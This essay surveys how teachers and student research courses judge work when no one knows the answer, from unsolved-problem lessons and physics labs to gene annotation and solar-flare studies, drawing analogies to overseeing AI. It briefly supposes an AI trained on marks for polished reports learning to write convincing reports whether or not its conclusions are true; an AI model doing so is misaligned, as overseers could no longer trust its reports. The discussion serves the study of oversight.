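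But 13 leads to 40, not 38. The rule takes 40 to 1 in eight more steps, but it takes 38 back in six steps to 22, which was already on Bernice's list. If she had continued from 38, she would have appeared to find a loop that never reaches 1, which would refute the conjecture. O'Dell doesn't mention the slip. An overseer who knew nothing about the conjecture could have caught it by redoing each step.

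### Working together

O'Dell encouraged the children to work together from the start, but in the first session they told one another "no peeking" and "you have to do it on your own". She recorded no remarks in favour of working together in the first five sessions, two in the sixth and three in the seventh. Even in the sixth session, Edward called another child a cheater for copying.

Some of the late collaboration was also copying. Becca told the girls at her table, "Every time I just do it and you all copy down." If all three then had the same labels, their agreement was hardly independent confirmation. An overseer who counts how many people or AI systems agree on an answer needs to know whether they worked it out separately.

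The sessions changed the children's view of mathematics very little. Beforehand, they had described it as adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, and most still did afterwards. Hector, one of the exceptions, compared school mathematics to a pie cut into four pieces, one for each operation, and said the unsolved problems had added a fifth, which he called "mystery".

Hector also said he had learned that unsolved problems "do have answers but people just haven't figured it out". O'Dell took this as a sign that he still thought of mathematics as finding answers. But Hector had a point, because either every tree has a graceful labelling or some tree doesn't, even if no one ever finds out which.

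### Marking work when the teacher has no answer

Benjamin Braun, a mathematician at the University of Kentucky, gives undergraduates problems that he can't solve either. His 2015 article *Famous Unsolved Math Problems as Homework* describes three that he had used, all unsolved at the time. One was the Collatz conjecture, and another was the Erdős–Straus conjecture, which states that for every whole number *n* from 2 upwards, 4/*n* is the sum of three fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

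The remaining problem is to show that for every positive whole number *n*,

σ(*n*) ≤ *H*ₙ + ln(*H*ₙ)·e^(*H*ₙ).

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and *H*ₙ is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. When *n* is 4, the left side is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and the right side is about 7.98. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that this statement is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. When Braun wrote, the hypothesis was still open and carried a $1,000,000 prize. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026, so the inequality always holds.

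A student can test any of these statements on a small number with little more than a calculator, but testing cannot cover every number. Braun usually lets students work on the problems in class for about fifteen minutes before telling them nobody has a solution. Until then, they assume they are doing ordinary arithmetic. He typically marks written work on how mature the investigation is and how clearly the student explains it.

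This is close to what Rancière recommended, except that Braun knows the subject. An exchange below his post shows how much this helps. A reader argued that the Collatz conjecture was obvious because halving an even number gives another even number, and so on down to 4, 2 and 1, while an odd number becomes even after one step. Braun replied that this works only for powers of 2, and gave 10 as an example of an even number with an odd factor. He could reject the proof without knowing whether the conjecture was true, because he only had to find a step that failed.

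The reader then worked through 10, found that it did reach 1, and asked what the problem was. Like the children with their labelled trees, the reader was treating an example as proof of the general claim.

Braun's marking works well for teaching, where nobody relies on the students' results. Using it to decide whether to accept an answer would be much riskier, because a mature and clearly written investigation can still reach a false conclusion. An AI system trained on such marks would probably learn to write mature and clear reports, whether or not its conclusions were true.

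Braun also asks students to write a three-page essay about their experience of the homework, and almost all of them discuss the open problems. Some describe relief and joy at having no right answer to find, and others describe frustration and immediate defeat. He gives no figures for either group. The students were writing to their own teacher, which may have made them more positive.

### Teachers who keep the answer to themselves

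Other teachers have known the answer and withheld it. Magdalene Lampert, an education researcher who taught a fifth-grade class, described this in *When the Problem Is Not the Question and the Solution Is Not the Answer* (1990). She thought children learn in school that "mathematical truth is determined when the answer is ratified by the teacher", a phrase O'Dell quotes.

In one lesson Lampert asked for the last digit of 7⁵, and the pupils suggested 1, 9 and 7. Lampert wrote up all three with question marks and asked for reasons. One pupil pointed out that 7⁴ is 2,401, so multiplying by 7 again must give a number ending in 7. The class could use this argument to settle the question without the teacher's verdict. But Lampert knew which argument was right, and could use that knowledge to decide whom to call on and when to move on. A teacher with an open problem can also ask for reasons, but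 doesn't know which line of argument to encourage.

Randi Engle and Faith Conant studied a longer dispute in *Guiding Principles for Fostering Productive Disciplinary Engagement* (2002). Fifth-graders were arguing about whether killer whales are whales or dolphins, and their sources seemed to disagree. From this case Engle and Conant drew four principles for getting students to argue productively:

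- The teacher encourages students to take on real intellectual problems.
- Students have the authority to address those problems themselves.
- They answer to one another and to the standards of the discipline.
- They have the resources to do all this.

Biologists already had an answer to the children's question. Killer whales belong to the dolphin family, and dolphins are toothed whales, so both sides were partly right. A teacher could look this up if the argument went badly wrong. On an open problem, the class has to rely much more on the standards of the discipline, and somebody has to know those standards well enough to apply them.

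### Mistakes that teachers let through

None of these authors measured how often a class or its teacher accepted something false. O'Dell recorded children's attitudes, emotions and ways of working, and Engle and Conant were interested in the quality of the argument. O'Dell, Braun and Lampert also taught the sessions they wrote about. O'Dell had a colleague interview the children and check part of her coding, but she had no comparison group and didn't measure how much mathematics the children learned. Her study is good evidence that children can search for patterns in a problem of this kind and keep going when frustrated, but it doesn't show whether the experience made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

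Recordings of two geometry workshops in Pune, India, provide some direct evidence of mistakes, because one of the instructors later checked the arguments for errors. A mathematics graduate student and a retired linguist ran the workshops in 2018 for pupils in grades 7 to 10, 23 at one school and 12 at the other. In an exercise they called "assumption digging", pupils started from a familiar claim and worked back to the assumptions behind it, while the instructors kept asking why they should believe each step.

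The claim was that two triangles have the same area if they share a base and lie between the same pair of parallel lines. The instructors knew a proof but let the pupils choose how to prove it, so the instructors had to judge some arguments they had never seen before.

At the first school, the pupils wanted to show that any triangle is half of a parallelogram. One boy suggested taking a copy of the triangle, turning it and joining the two, which is correct if "turning" means rotating the copy half a turn. But at the board he seemed to gesture that he was flipping the triangle over, as in a mirror, and both instructors accepted this. It worked for the triangle on the board, which had two equal sides.

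Another boy, whom the instructor calls Manu, then drew a right-angled triangle and flipped it along one of its shorter sides. The result was a larger triangle, not a parallelogram, so this one drawing showed that the instructors had been wrong. A girl proposed flipping along the longest side instead, but this usually gives a four-sided figure that isn't a parallelogram either. The pupils eventually constructed a parallelogram by drawing a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side and marking off that side's length on it.

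At the second school, nobody in the room caught the mistake in a proof by a pupil called Arnav. The instructors had expected a proof using parallelograms, but Arnav dropped a perpendicular from the top of a triangle to its base, cutting the triangle into two right-angled triangles. If their bases are *b* and *b*′ and their height is *h*, the total area is *bh*/2 + *b*′*h*/2, or half the whole base times the height.

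A young man helping with the workshop noticed that this fails when the triangle leans so far that the perpendicular lands outside the base. A pupil replied that every triangle has at least one side for which the perpendicular lands inside it. This is true, and the instructors accepted it as a repair.

The repair doesn't work, because the original claim is about one particular base, the one on the parallel line. Choosing a different side proves the formula for that side but leaves the original case unproved. Subtracting one right-angled triangle from another, instead of adding them, would fix Arnav's method, but no one suggested this. The gap was probably harder to see because the pupil had answered the objection with a true statement about a different side, and because everyone in the room already believed the conclusion. The instructor found it only when reviewing the recording, and the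 pupils had left thinking the proof was sound.

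## Controlled comparisons of open and guided inquiry

The pupils and instructors in Pune may have missed the gap in Arnav's proof because they already believed its conclusion. Researchers have studied more closely what happens in university physics laboratories when students think they know the right result.

For *Confirming what we know*, Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018) read the lab notes of 107 groups of students at two research universities and a community college. Each group tested whether a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing back and forth, depends on how far it swings. The instructors gave them the formula *T* = 2π√(*ℓ*/*g*), where *T* is the period, *ℓ* the length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The formula doesn't include the size of the swing, but it is an approximation that works only for small swings. A pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side takes about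 0.8% longer than the formula predicts, and a careful group can detect the difference.

To compare two sets of timings, the students divided the difference between the averages by its uncertainty. A value below 1 meant the sets were indistinguishable, and a value above 3 meant they differed. Forty groups got a value above 3, so their measurements were good enough to show that the formula failed. The instructors wanted students to follow their evidence and didn't require any particular outcome.

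About 30% of the groups nevertheless recorded what Stein and colleagues call questionable research practices. One group thought its high value meant that the experiment "was not very accurate", but the experiment could just as well have been accurate enough to reveal a flaw in the formula. Three groups deliberately inflated their uncertainties. Multiplying the uncertainty by ten reduces a value of 4, which indicates a clear difference, to 0.4, which counts as no difference.

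Nine in ten groups with questionable practices showed at some point that they wanted to confirm the formula. Groups that skewed their work towards confirming it got similar measurements and a similar mix of conclusions overall to groups with no questionable practices. But they were less likely to reject the formula when their own data contradicted it. The formula fails at this precision, so a group that adjusted its data to fit made its answer worse.

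The link between wanting to confirm the formula and mishandling the data is only a correlation. The 30% figure is probably too low because it counts only what students wrote down. In *How expectations of confirmation influence students' experimentation decisions in introductory labs* (2020), Smith, Stein and Holmes added surveys, interviews and video, and the recordings suggested the practices were more common than in the students' notes. Students mishandled data even though their instructors had told them the lab had a different purpose. Most had previously taken labs that aimed to confirm textbook results, some with detailed instructions and some without. The researchers suspect that the aim of confirming results does more harm than detailed instructions do.

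Students can also fail to engage with a conflict at all. In *Not engaging with problems in the lab*, Phillips, Sundstrom and colleagues (2021) studied a lab in which students measured how falling objects accelerate and compared the results with two models, one with air resistance and one without. Neither model works for a beach ball. Some students noticed this and investigated, but others treated the lab as a set of requirements to get through and never engaged with the problem.

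An expected answer can help an investigation too. *Dynamics of productive confirmation framing in an introductory lab* (Descamps, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes students who expected to confirm a result, failed to, and took the mismatch seriously enough to look for faults and develop their own measures and apparatus. When the expected answer is right, a mismatch is a warning of a mistake. On an open problem, a surprising result could be a mistake or a discovery, and the overseer can't use the expected answer to tell which.

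### Holding back a known answer

For *The Problem with Answers* (2006), the education researcher Erin Marie Furtak observed three middle-school science teachers guiding students towards answers that the teachers already had. The students wanted those answers, so the teachers had to find ways to withhold them. A student in this position can learn a lot by watching the teacher's reactions instead of the experiment. *Instructing nontraditional physics labs* (2023) describes similar behaviour at university, where students who expect to confirm a result tend to rely on the instructor or the manual because they think an authority has already settled the outcome.

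This expectation is common. In a large survey cited by Descamps and colleagues, 66% of students in first-year physics courses agreed that the main purpose of experiments is to confirm known results. For another study, Hayes and Gouvea interviewed a student called Caleigh, who reasoned that all the groups had the same procedure, so any discrepancy must be a mistake. Later in the semester, when students designed their own experiments with open-ended results, she took more responsibility for working out what the evidence meant.

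Teachers can present the same experiment with the expected answer more or less prominent. Descamps, Tobin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from pendulums*, compare the pendulum labs they designed for three universities. Students at Cornell test the pendulum formula, students at Tufts test a claim by Galileo, and students at the University of Washington Bothell study what affects the period without starting from a claim to confirm. The paper compares the designs and the reasons for them, so it doesn't establish which version works best.

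Some evidence links open-ended lab work to more expert views of experimental physics. Physics education researchers have used E-CLASS, a 30-statement survey that compares students' views with those of experts, at more than 75 institutions, most of them in the United States. *Improvement or selection?* (2017) reports that students in courses with at least some open-ended activities did better on the survey than students in courses with only guided labs. The original comparison, *Open-ended versus guided laboratory activities* (2016), covered both introductory and more advanced courses. But instructors chose how to teach, and those who set open-ended work may differ in other ways. The survey also measures students' views, and a student could give all the expert answers and still mishandle data.

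An overseer of an open problem has no answer to hide, but may still strongly expect a particular one. For example, a computer scientist who expects P and NP to differ might look less hard for a gap in a proof that they differ. People judging AI answers might also look less hard for errors when an answer fits what they already believe.

### How much guidance helps

Education researchers have long disagreed about how much guidance students need. *Open-ended investigations in high school science* recounts an exchange from 2006, in which Kirschner and colleagues argued that minimally guided teaching fits badly with what psychologists know about working memory. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues replied that their argument grouped together methods with very different amounts of guidance, and that inquiry can be highly guided.

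Several teams have pooled the results of studies that compared teaching methods. They report effect sizes, which are differences between group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With an effect size of 0.5, the average student in the higher-scoring group typically scores above about 69% of the other group.

*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined 164 studies. Students who had to discover things without help learned less than students who received explicit instruction, with an effect size of −0.38. But when teachers supported the discovery, for instance by giving feedback or asking students to explain their reasoning, students learned more than they did with other forms of teaching, with an effect size of 0.30. Furtak, Seidel and colleagues (2012) found an average effect size of 0.50 in favor of inquiry teaching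 across 37 studies of school science. The advantage was about 0.40 larger in studies where teachers led the activities than in those where students did.

Lazonder and Harmsen (2016) analyzed 72 studies that compared different amounts of guidance within inquiry. Guidance improved what students learned by 0.50 standard deviations and the quality of the work they produced during the inquiry by 0.71. The type of guidance affected the quality of the work but had no detectable effect on what students learned. Quality is the more relevant measure for an overseer who has to accept or reject a piece of work, although teachers mainly care about learning.

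Some methods deliberately postpone help. Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies in which students either attempted a problem before being taught how to solve it or were taught first. Attempting the problem first had an advantage, with an effect size of 0.36, but teaching first worked better for children in grades 2 to 5 and for general skills that aren't tied to one subject. The method also relies on a teacher who can eventually explain the solution and show students where their attempts fell short, which isn't possible with an open problem.

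These averages don't measure how well guidance works when the teacher doesn't know the answer. The studies mostly tested whether students learned something the researchers already knew, and teachers used that knowledge to give hints, correct mistakes and choose which ideas to pursue.

### Guidance that doesn't require the answer

A teacher can give some kinds of guidance without knowing the answer. Anyone who understands the statistics can point out that two averages differ by four times their uncertainty and ask what the students will do about it. But a teacher who tells students that air also pushes upwards on a beach ball has to know what the students' models leave out.

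There is good evidence that this second kind of guidance can help. Stanford (2015) reported on an experiment in which the physicists Holmes, Wieman and Bonn had students in an introductory lab repeatedly compare measurements with other measurements or with a model, decide how to follow up, and act on the decision. These students were 12 times as likely as a control group to propose or make improvements to their methods without prompting, and four times as likely to use their data to identify and explain a limitation of a physical model.

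The instructors could ask for these decisions without knowing how a pendulum behaves, but the researchers needed that knowledge to recognise which limitations were real. The experiment therefore shows that guidance on method can lead students towards a right answer, but not how an overseer would recognise that answer on an open problem.

Teachers can also grade work by its method. *CURE-like, not cure-all* (Markert, Verostek and colleagues, 2026) describes a course in which teaching assistants gave a group the top grade if it stated its claim clearly, its evidence supported the claim, and its notes showed that the students had collected the evidence themselves. An assistant can apply this standard without knowing the correct result. It is stricter than grading effort, because a diligent group loses marks if its evidence doesn't support its claim. But a group with a faulty instrument could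 meet the standard and still be wrong if nothing in its notes revealed the fault.

Even guiding students on method takes some knowledge. Asking them to repeat a measurement takes very little, but judging whether they have repeated it often enough takes some statistics, and judging whether the instrument measures the right thing may require a specialist.

### Research courses and ordinary laboratory courses

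Research courses are closer to the problem of overseeing open questions, because the instructor doesn't know the result either. The largest comparison here, *Length of course-based undergraduate research experiences (CURE) impacts student learning* (DeChenne-Peters, Rakus and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,478 students taught by 22 instructors at 19 American institutions. Its research courses were on malate dehydrogenase, the enzyme that students in Provost's programme investigate. A full semester of research was taken by 326 students, while 549 did a shorter research project, usually about six weeks long, within an ordinary lab course. The other 603 took ordinary lab courses, which ranged from confirming known results to designing experiments whose outcome the instructor knew.

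The students' reports suggest that the courses did differ in who knew the answer. Students in the full-semester courses reported the largest gains from work where nobody knew the outcome, followed by those who did the shorter project.

The researchers then measured several kinds of learning:

| Measure | Full-semester research course compared with ordinary labs |
|---|---|
| Designing an experiment | higher |
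| Scientific literacy test | no significant difference |
| Students' own ratings of what they gained | no significant difference |
| Plans to do research in future | higher |
| Grades a year later | no significant difference |
| Staying in science a year later | no significant difference |

Students in the shorter research project did not differ significantly in experimental design from those in ordinary labs or those in the full-semester course. Scores on the literacy test fell slightly in all three groups, perhaps because students were tired of surveys and had no grade at stake.

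The improvement in experimental design is the most relevant result. Students described how they would test a claim, and instructors from other institutions checked each description for ten features of a good experiment. The markers could judge the method without knowing what the experiment would find. But two markers often disagreed, with a correlation of 0.67 between their scores at the end of the course. The study was also not randomised, and students in the research courses did more reading, proposal writing and repeating of experiments. Any of these differences could have caused the improvement, whether or not anyone knew the answers.

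Markert and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors. They place labs on a scale by who knows the answer, from everyone in the class, to only the instructor, to scientists outside the class, to nobody. They treat relevance to current research as a separate scale. For example, a class might measure objects from home whose properties nobody in the room knows, without producing anything a researcher would want.

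The experiment compared two versions of an introductory physics course with 1,114 students over two semesters. Some students used springs, pendulums and circuits, while others used detectors for muons, which are particles produced when cosmic rays strike the atmosphere. Both groups chose their own projects later in the course. Each lab section's version depended on the room the registrar assigned it, and students couldn't see this when they enrolled.

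The muon detectors made no clear difference to critical thinking, confidence, sense of control, belonging or feeling recognised as a physicist. The muon students scored about 0.14 standard deviations lower on critical thinking, but the gap was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). It was significant among physics majors, and also when the researchers counted only students who had completed both surveys. Relevance to real research may even have been a slight distraction.

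This result provides little evidence about the effect of not knowing the answer, because the experiment varied only how relevant the work was to current physics. In both versions, students didn't know the results and often the instructor didn't either, but none of the projects was meant to answer an open scientific question.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results. In one chemistry study that Markert and colleagues discuss, students in research courses had a more sophisticated understanding of experiments and theories. But Beck and colleagues combined 24 studies and found that students in research courses didn't report meaningfully more discovery or relevance than students in other experimental labs. Perhaps students feel they are discovering something when a question is new to them, even if somebody else has already answered it.

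None of these measures shows whether research courses produce correct findings. A student can become better at designing experiments, enjoy the course and decide on a scientific career even if the result they reported later turns out to be false.

### One research course, nine teaching assistants

Students on the same research course can have very different experiences. Goodwin, Cary and Shortlidge (2022), in *Not the same CURE*, studied 20 lab sections of an introductory biology course, taught by nine graduate teaching assistants. The students collected soil and tried to isolate bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are so diverse that any a student isolates is probably new to science. None of the assistants specialised in bacteriophages, but all attended a two-day training session and weekly meetings.

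The researchers talked with 406 students while the assistants were out of the room. Students of six assistants made mostly positive comments, while students of the other three made mostly negative ones. In a survey, students of three assistants also reported doing significantly more collaborating, repeating and discovering than students of two others.

Some students carried out research without understanding it. One said they often added a substance because it was in the instructions, with "no idea why we have to". Other students were afraid to ask questions in case the assistant got angry. This fear is a particular problem when nobody knows the answer, because the assistant has no expected result to compare a strange one with, and may only learn that something has gone wrong if a student mentions it.

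Students can experience work on an open scientific question as a procedure to follow. On average, only about 14% of an assistant's students listed discovery among the things their assistant cared about most, while 61% listed learning scientific techniques. Many students also thought that solving problems independently was a low priority for their assistant. Four of the nine assistants doubted that the course offered much real discovery, partly because other scientists might never use the viruses it catalogued.

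Goodwin and colleagues studied one course at one university and compared students' impressions, not the quality of their results. Their findings still make it hard to treat research courses as a single method that either works or doesn't, because an assistant can change what students check and whether they report problems.

### Philosophy lessons in English primary schools

In Philosophy for Children, the teacher often has no agreed answer to give. Pupils choose a question, such as whether it is ever right to tell a lie, and discuss it while the teacher asks for reasons, examples and counterexamples. Two large randomised trials in England, both funded by the Education Endowment Foundation, tested whether these discussions improve attainment in ordinary school subjects.

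In the first study, Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015) compared 22 schools that started the philosophy programme with 26 that waited. Pupils in the schools that started made more progress in reading (effect size 0.12) and mathematics (0.10), but their progress in writing differed little. The reported gain in reading was larger for disadvantaged pupils.

The second trial, which the National Foundation for Educational Research reported in 2021, involved 198 schools. Its main test was whether the programme improved reading among pupils eligible for free school meals, the group that had seemed to benefit most in the first trial. It found no evidence of an improvement.

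The first result may well have been partly due to chance. Pupils in the philosophy schools started with slightly lower scores, and the researchers compared how much each group gained. A group that starts lower often catches up without help, because some of its low scores were bad luck. Schools also differ from one another. If 15% of the variation in pupils' progress comes from the school they attend, a difference of 0.1 between a group of 22 schools and a group of 26 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The later trial had about four times as many schools and named its main outcome in advance, so its result deserves more weight. Differences in how teachers ran the discussions could also have contributed, but the two trials can't distinguish this from chance.

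Neither result shows whether the discussions made pupils better at judging answers to open questions. The trials measured attainment with tests that had answer keys, and a pupil could get much better at spotting a weak argument about lying without scoring higher in reading.

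## How research courses check results nobody knew in advance

Some research courses publish their students' findings, so somebody has to decide which ones are good enough. The students are beginners, and the instructor doesn't know the right answers. But the instructor can let students practise on solved cases, tell them how much evidence a claim needs, and decide in advance what happens when two students disagree.

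### Finding genes in fruit flies

The Genomics Education Partnership, a network of more than 200 American institutions, has undergraduates locate genes in the DNA of fruit flies. Each student proposes a gene model, which marks where each protein-coding part of a gene starts and stops. Biologists have thoroughly studied the genes of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and students use them as a guide to the same genes in its less-studied relatives. By January 2023, students had built 2,394 models.

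*Manual annotation of Drosophila genes* (Rele, Sandlin and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and includes a worked example for beginners. The student first searches the new species' DNA for a stretch that would make a similar protein, and checks that the neighbouring genes match too. The student then places each coding part separately and adjusts its ends, often by only one or two letters of DNA. The evidence for these adjustments includes predictions from several programs and, for most species, data on which stretches of DNA the fly's cells copy into RNA.

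A computer program then checks the model against the usual rules for genes. For example, the total length should be a multiple of three, because cells read the code three letters at a time. In one model of a gene called *chico*, the first coding part ended one letter too early. The program found false stop signals in six later parts and a total length of 2,807 letters. Extending the first part by one letter cleared all the errors and gave a length of 2,808, a multiple of three.

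The program can catch a slip like this without a correct model to compare against. But Rele and colleagues warn that an "entirely incorrect model" can pass every check, for instance when a student picks the wrong gene but describes it perfectly.

At least two students therefore model each gene independently. A more experienced student, called a reconciler, compares their models alongside the evidence and builds the final version, resolving differences by the evidence rather than by vote. If a student has modelled the wrong gene, the reconciler asks another team member for a new model, so that there are still two to compare. The reconciler then drafts a short article, which the original students and their teachers review before it goes to a journal.

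Of 310 student models, 83% agreed with the final version. Among the rest, 41% had a coding part that began or ended in the wrong place, 38% left out or mislabelled one of the gene's alternative forms, 19% had missing or extra coding parts, and 2% described the wrong gene. The 83% measures agreement and could overstate accuracy, because if the students and the reconciler made the same mistake, the students' models would still count as correct.

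The students sometimes do better than software. In one species, a standard automatic system missed a form of the gene *Akt* because that form begins with an unusual start signal. Students found it, helped by seeing the same signal in *D. melanogaster*. But one student model of *Akt* included a coding part that probably doesn't belong to the gene, and the reconciler left it out.

### How much a second student adds

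Rele and colleagues say this procedure relies on the assumption that one student will often make an error, but two students working independently will rarely make the same one. A simple calculation shows how much the procedure depends on this assumption.

Suppose two students each get 10% of genes wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of genes. Both are right on 81%, and exactly one is wrong on the remaining 18%. Comparing the students' models reveals that 18%, plus any genes both got wrong in different ways.

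Now suppose the students share half their errors because they had the same training or instructions. Each is wrong on 10% of genes, so both are wrong on at least 5%. A third student with the same training would make those shared errors too, so all three would be wrong on at least 5% of genes, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent.

Sharing errors also makes the students agree more often. They agree on at most 82% of genes when their errors are independent, and on about 90% when half their errors are shared. An overseer who saw only the agreement rate might think the pair with shared errors was more accurate, even though it let through at least five times as many errors.

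The reconciler can make mistakes too. The independent pair disagrees on 18% of genes, so if the reconciler settles one in ten of those disagreements wrongly, another 1.8% of genes will have errors. That is more than the 1% that both students got wrong.

An instructor could estimate how many errors students share by mixing in genes whose answers experts have already settled. Two students who each got 10% of 200 such genes wrong would both be wrong on about 2 if their errors were independent, and on about 10 if they shared half their errors. The estimate would be too low if these genes were easier than the rest.

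The fruit-fly students probably share some errors. They all assume that a gene has changed as little as possible from the *D. melanogaster* version unless there is good evidence otherwise. This is sensible, but when a gene has changed and the evidence doesn't show it, they will all make the same mistake. The risk is greatest where there is little evidence, and one of the project's 27 species has no RNA data. The students also all work from the same published DNA sequences, which may contain mistakes.

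An earlier project of the partnership, reported in *Drosophila Muller F Elements Maintain a Distinct Set of Genomic Properties* (Leung, Shaffer and colleagues, 2015), used a physical test to catch mistakes in the sequence. At least two students independently corrected each piece of sequence, and experienced students worked with staff to reconcile the results. The team also cut the DNA itself with four enzymes, each of which cuts at a particular short sequence, and measured the fragments. The fragment lengths predicted from the corrected sequence had to match the measured lengths for at least two of the four enzymes.

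This test can show that a long stretch of DNA is in the wrong place even if every student believes it is in the right one. It would miss most single-letter substitutions, because they change fragment lengths only if they create or destroy a cutting site. The resulting paper had 1,014 authors, more than 900 of them undergraduates (McIntyre 2026, *When learning becomes doing*).

### Finding genes in viruses

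SEA-PHAGES, a programme led by the University of Pittsburgh and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, supports a similar course at more than 100 colleges and universities. Students isolate bacteriophages from the environment in the first semester and annotate their genes in the second. They start with the output of two gene-finding programs, Glimmer and GeneMark, and correct it using other evidence. *High-Performance Genome Annotation for a Safer and Faster-Developing Phage Therapy* describes how several students and an experienced teacher study each genome, one feature at a time.

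If a class works on a genome together, the teacher can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the rest of the genome. But the class's agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement between two students in the fruit-fly project who worked separately, because one confident person may have persuaded everyone else.

*A Method for Improving the Accuracy and Efficiency of Bacteriophage Genome Annotation* (Salisbury and Tsourkas, 2019) turns the programme's guidelines into a points system. A possible gene earns a point for each of up to eight programs that identify it, and more points for DNA patterns typical of genes and for matches with known proteins. It loses points if it is very short or overlaps too much with a well-supported gene. Annotators keep anything with 3 points or more, discard anything with 0 or fewer, and consider the rest case by case.

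The researchers tested the system on two viruses whose genes biologists know unusually well, and on a random sequence of 40,000 letters.

| DNA tested | Real genes | Real genes found | False genes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda virus | 73 | 65 | 4 |
| Patience virus | 110 | 109 | 1 |
| Random sequence | 0 | – | 8 |

The random sequence has no real genes, so any gene an annotator accepts in it is false. An instructor could use a sequence like this to measure how often annotators accept false genes, without knowing the genes of any real virus. The points system did much better on it than Glimmer, which accepted 47 false genes.

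The random sequence also revealed an error shared by the four versions of GeneMark tested, which gave identical results and picked out six of the eight false genes. The system counts each version as a separate program, so one GeneMark mistake could give a false gene four points. That is enough to keep the gene unless it loses points elsewhere.

The results for the two real viruses may be too favourable. Their genes were already in public databases, and the researchers don't mention excluding those entries when they searched for matches. If they left them in, the search would have revealed many of the answers. The test also covered only the researchers' own stricter system, so the table doesn't give an error rate for SEA-PHAGES students.

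Database matches can also spread old mistakes. If an earlier annotator marked a false gene in one virus, the next annotator may treat it as evidence for the same false gene in a similar virus. Two students working separately can therefore make the same error if they consult the same database. *Thirteen quick tips for bacteriophage genome annotation* offers standards partly to stop such errors from spreading.

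### Counting bacteria in soil

Some student errors are much easier to catch. In another research course, students spread diluted soil on plates with and without the antibiotic tetracycline, count the colonies that grow, and calculate what share of the bacteria are resistant. Fuhrmeister, Larson and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Antimicrobial Resistance Through Student-Driven Research and Environmental Surveillance*, report calculation errors in about a third of earlier entries.

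The course's website now repeats each calculation and warns the student if the results differ. It displays a result only if the student has entered two sets of plates from the same soil, with counts that differ by no more than 50%. Only 20% of 294 entries met this standard. Students did not necessarily get the other 80% wrong, because some plates were contaminated or had too many or too few colonies to count.

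The website can't check the counts themselves, so two students count separately and then agree on a number. But if a student put too little tetracycline in both sets of plates, the sets could match closely even though the result was wrong.

### Measuring solar flares

The Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, is far hotter than its surface, and physicists disagree about why. One explanation is that huge numbers of nanoflares, each too small to observe directly, heat the corona. Another is that the heat comes from Alfvén waves, which travel along magnetic fields. In *Coronal Heating as Determined by the Solar Flare Frequency Distribution*, Mason, Werth and colleagues (2023) tested the nanoflare explanation with the help of more than 1,400 students in an introductory physics lab at the University of Colorado Boulder.

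The test depends on how much more common flares become as they get smaller. Suppose the number of flares with energy close to *E* is proportional to *E*^(−α). If α is 2, flares between 1 and 10 units of energy release as much in total as those between 10 and 100. If α is above 2, the smaller flares release more in total, so nanoflares could supply enough heat. If α is below 2, the smaller flares release less, and nanoflares probably can't heat the corona.

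The students worked in teams of three or four. Each team chose a flare from a satellite's X-ray record, subtracted the background level, decided when the flare began and ended, and added up its energy. Choosing the background level and the start and end times often requires judgement. In a recent study of similar data, an automatic method could handle only 17% of cases.

Teams then reviewed one another's work anonymously, with several students assigned to each flare. They looked for clear mistakes, such as a wrong unit conversion, and for cases where the choice of method greatly affected the answer. After the teams revised and submitted their work, senior researchers went through the results flare by flare. They cut the 607 entries to 350 by removing repeat analyses of the same flare, then to 212 by removing flares with overlaps, unreliable backgrounds or other problems.

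The repeat analyses could have shown how much teams differed when they measured the same flare, but Mason and colleagues give no figure. When more than two teams had analysed a flare, the researchers kept the result closest to the average, which protects against one team's blunder. When exactly two teams had analysed it, they chose one result at random, so if one of the two was wrong, they would keep the wrong one half the time.

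The researchers found that α was 1.63 ± 0.03, well below 2, but the stated uncertainty seems too small to cover differences in method. Estimates from earlier studies of the Sun often differ by more than their stated uncertainties, and in one study, subtracting the background changed the estimate from 2.03 to 1.88.

Two of the paper's other figures are also hard to reconcile with the result. In the full catalogue of 18,833 flares, the corresponding slope for peak brightness is 2.16. In the students' flares, peak brightness is proportional to energy to the power 0.97. If both relationships held exactly, α would be 1 + 0.97 × (2.16 − 1), or about 2.1, which would favour nanoflares. Scatter in the measurements might explain the difference, but Mason and colleagues don't discuss it. Checking individual flares more carefully wouldn't resolve this, because the question is how the researchers combined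 them. An overseer can notice this kind of inconsistency without knowing what heats the corona.

The researchers also compared three flares with measurements from a second satellite, and the energies differed by 15% to 29%. This mainly checked the first satellite's calibration. The researchers reused the students' background period and start and end times for the second satellite, so a poor choice of times would have affected both sets of measurements.

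Mason and colleagues say at one point that the result suggests waves are the dominant source of heat, but elsewhere they say only that waves are important. They also note that many studies find values close to 2, and conclude that both processes are probably important. The more cautious reading fits the evidence better.

### Solar cells that died early

In 2024 the same university started a research course on perovskite solar cells, which are easier to make than silicon cells but wear out sooner. *Design and Initial Evaluation of a Photovoltaics-focused Course-based Undergraduate Research Experience* (Merritt and Lewandowski, 2026) describes the first semester, when 127 students investigated how heat and light damage the cells. A scientist from a national laboratory helped set the research question and met the students.

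The students first spent two weeks learning to use the instruments on unstressed cells, which also gave them a baseline for each cell. Each team then chose a temperature and a colour of light and measured its cell every week. Later, teams used the whole class's data to answer their own questions and revised their proposals after comments from a teaching assistant.

After the first week of stress, many cells failed. A team looking only at its own dead cell couldn't know whether it had mishandled the cell or learned something about the effects of heat. But so many teams had the same problem that a fault in the cells was more likely. The staff traced it to a manufacturing defect. The instructor told the class immediately and kept them informed, and the course changed the stress conditions and gave students new cells.

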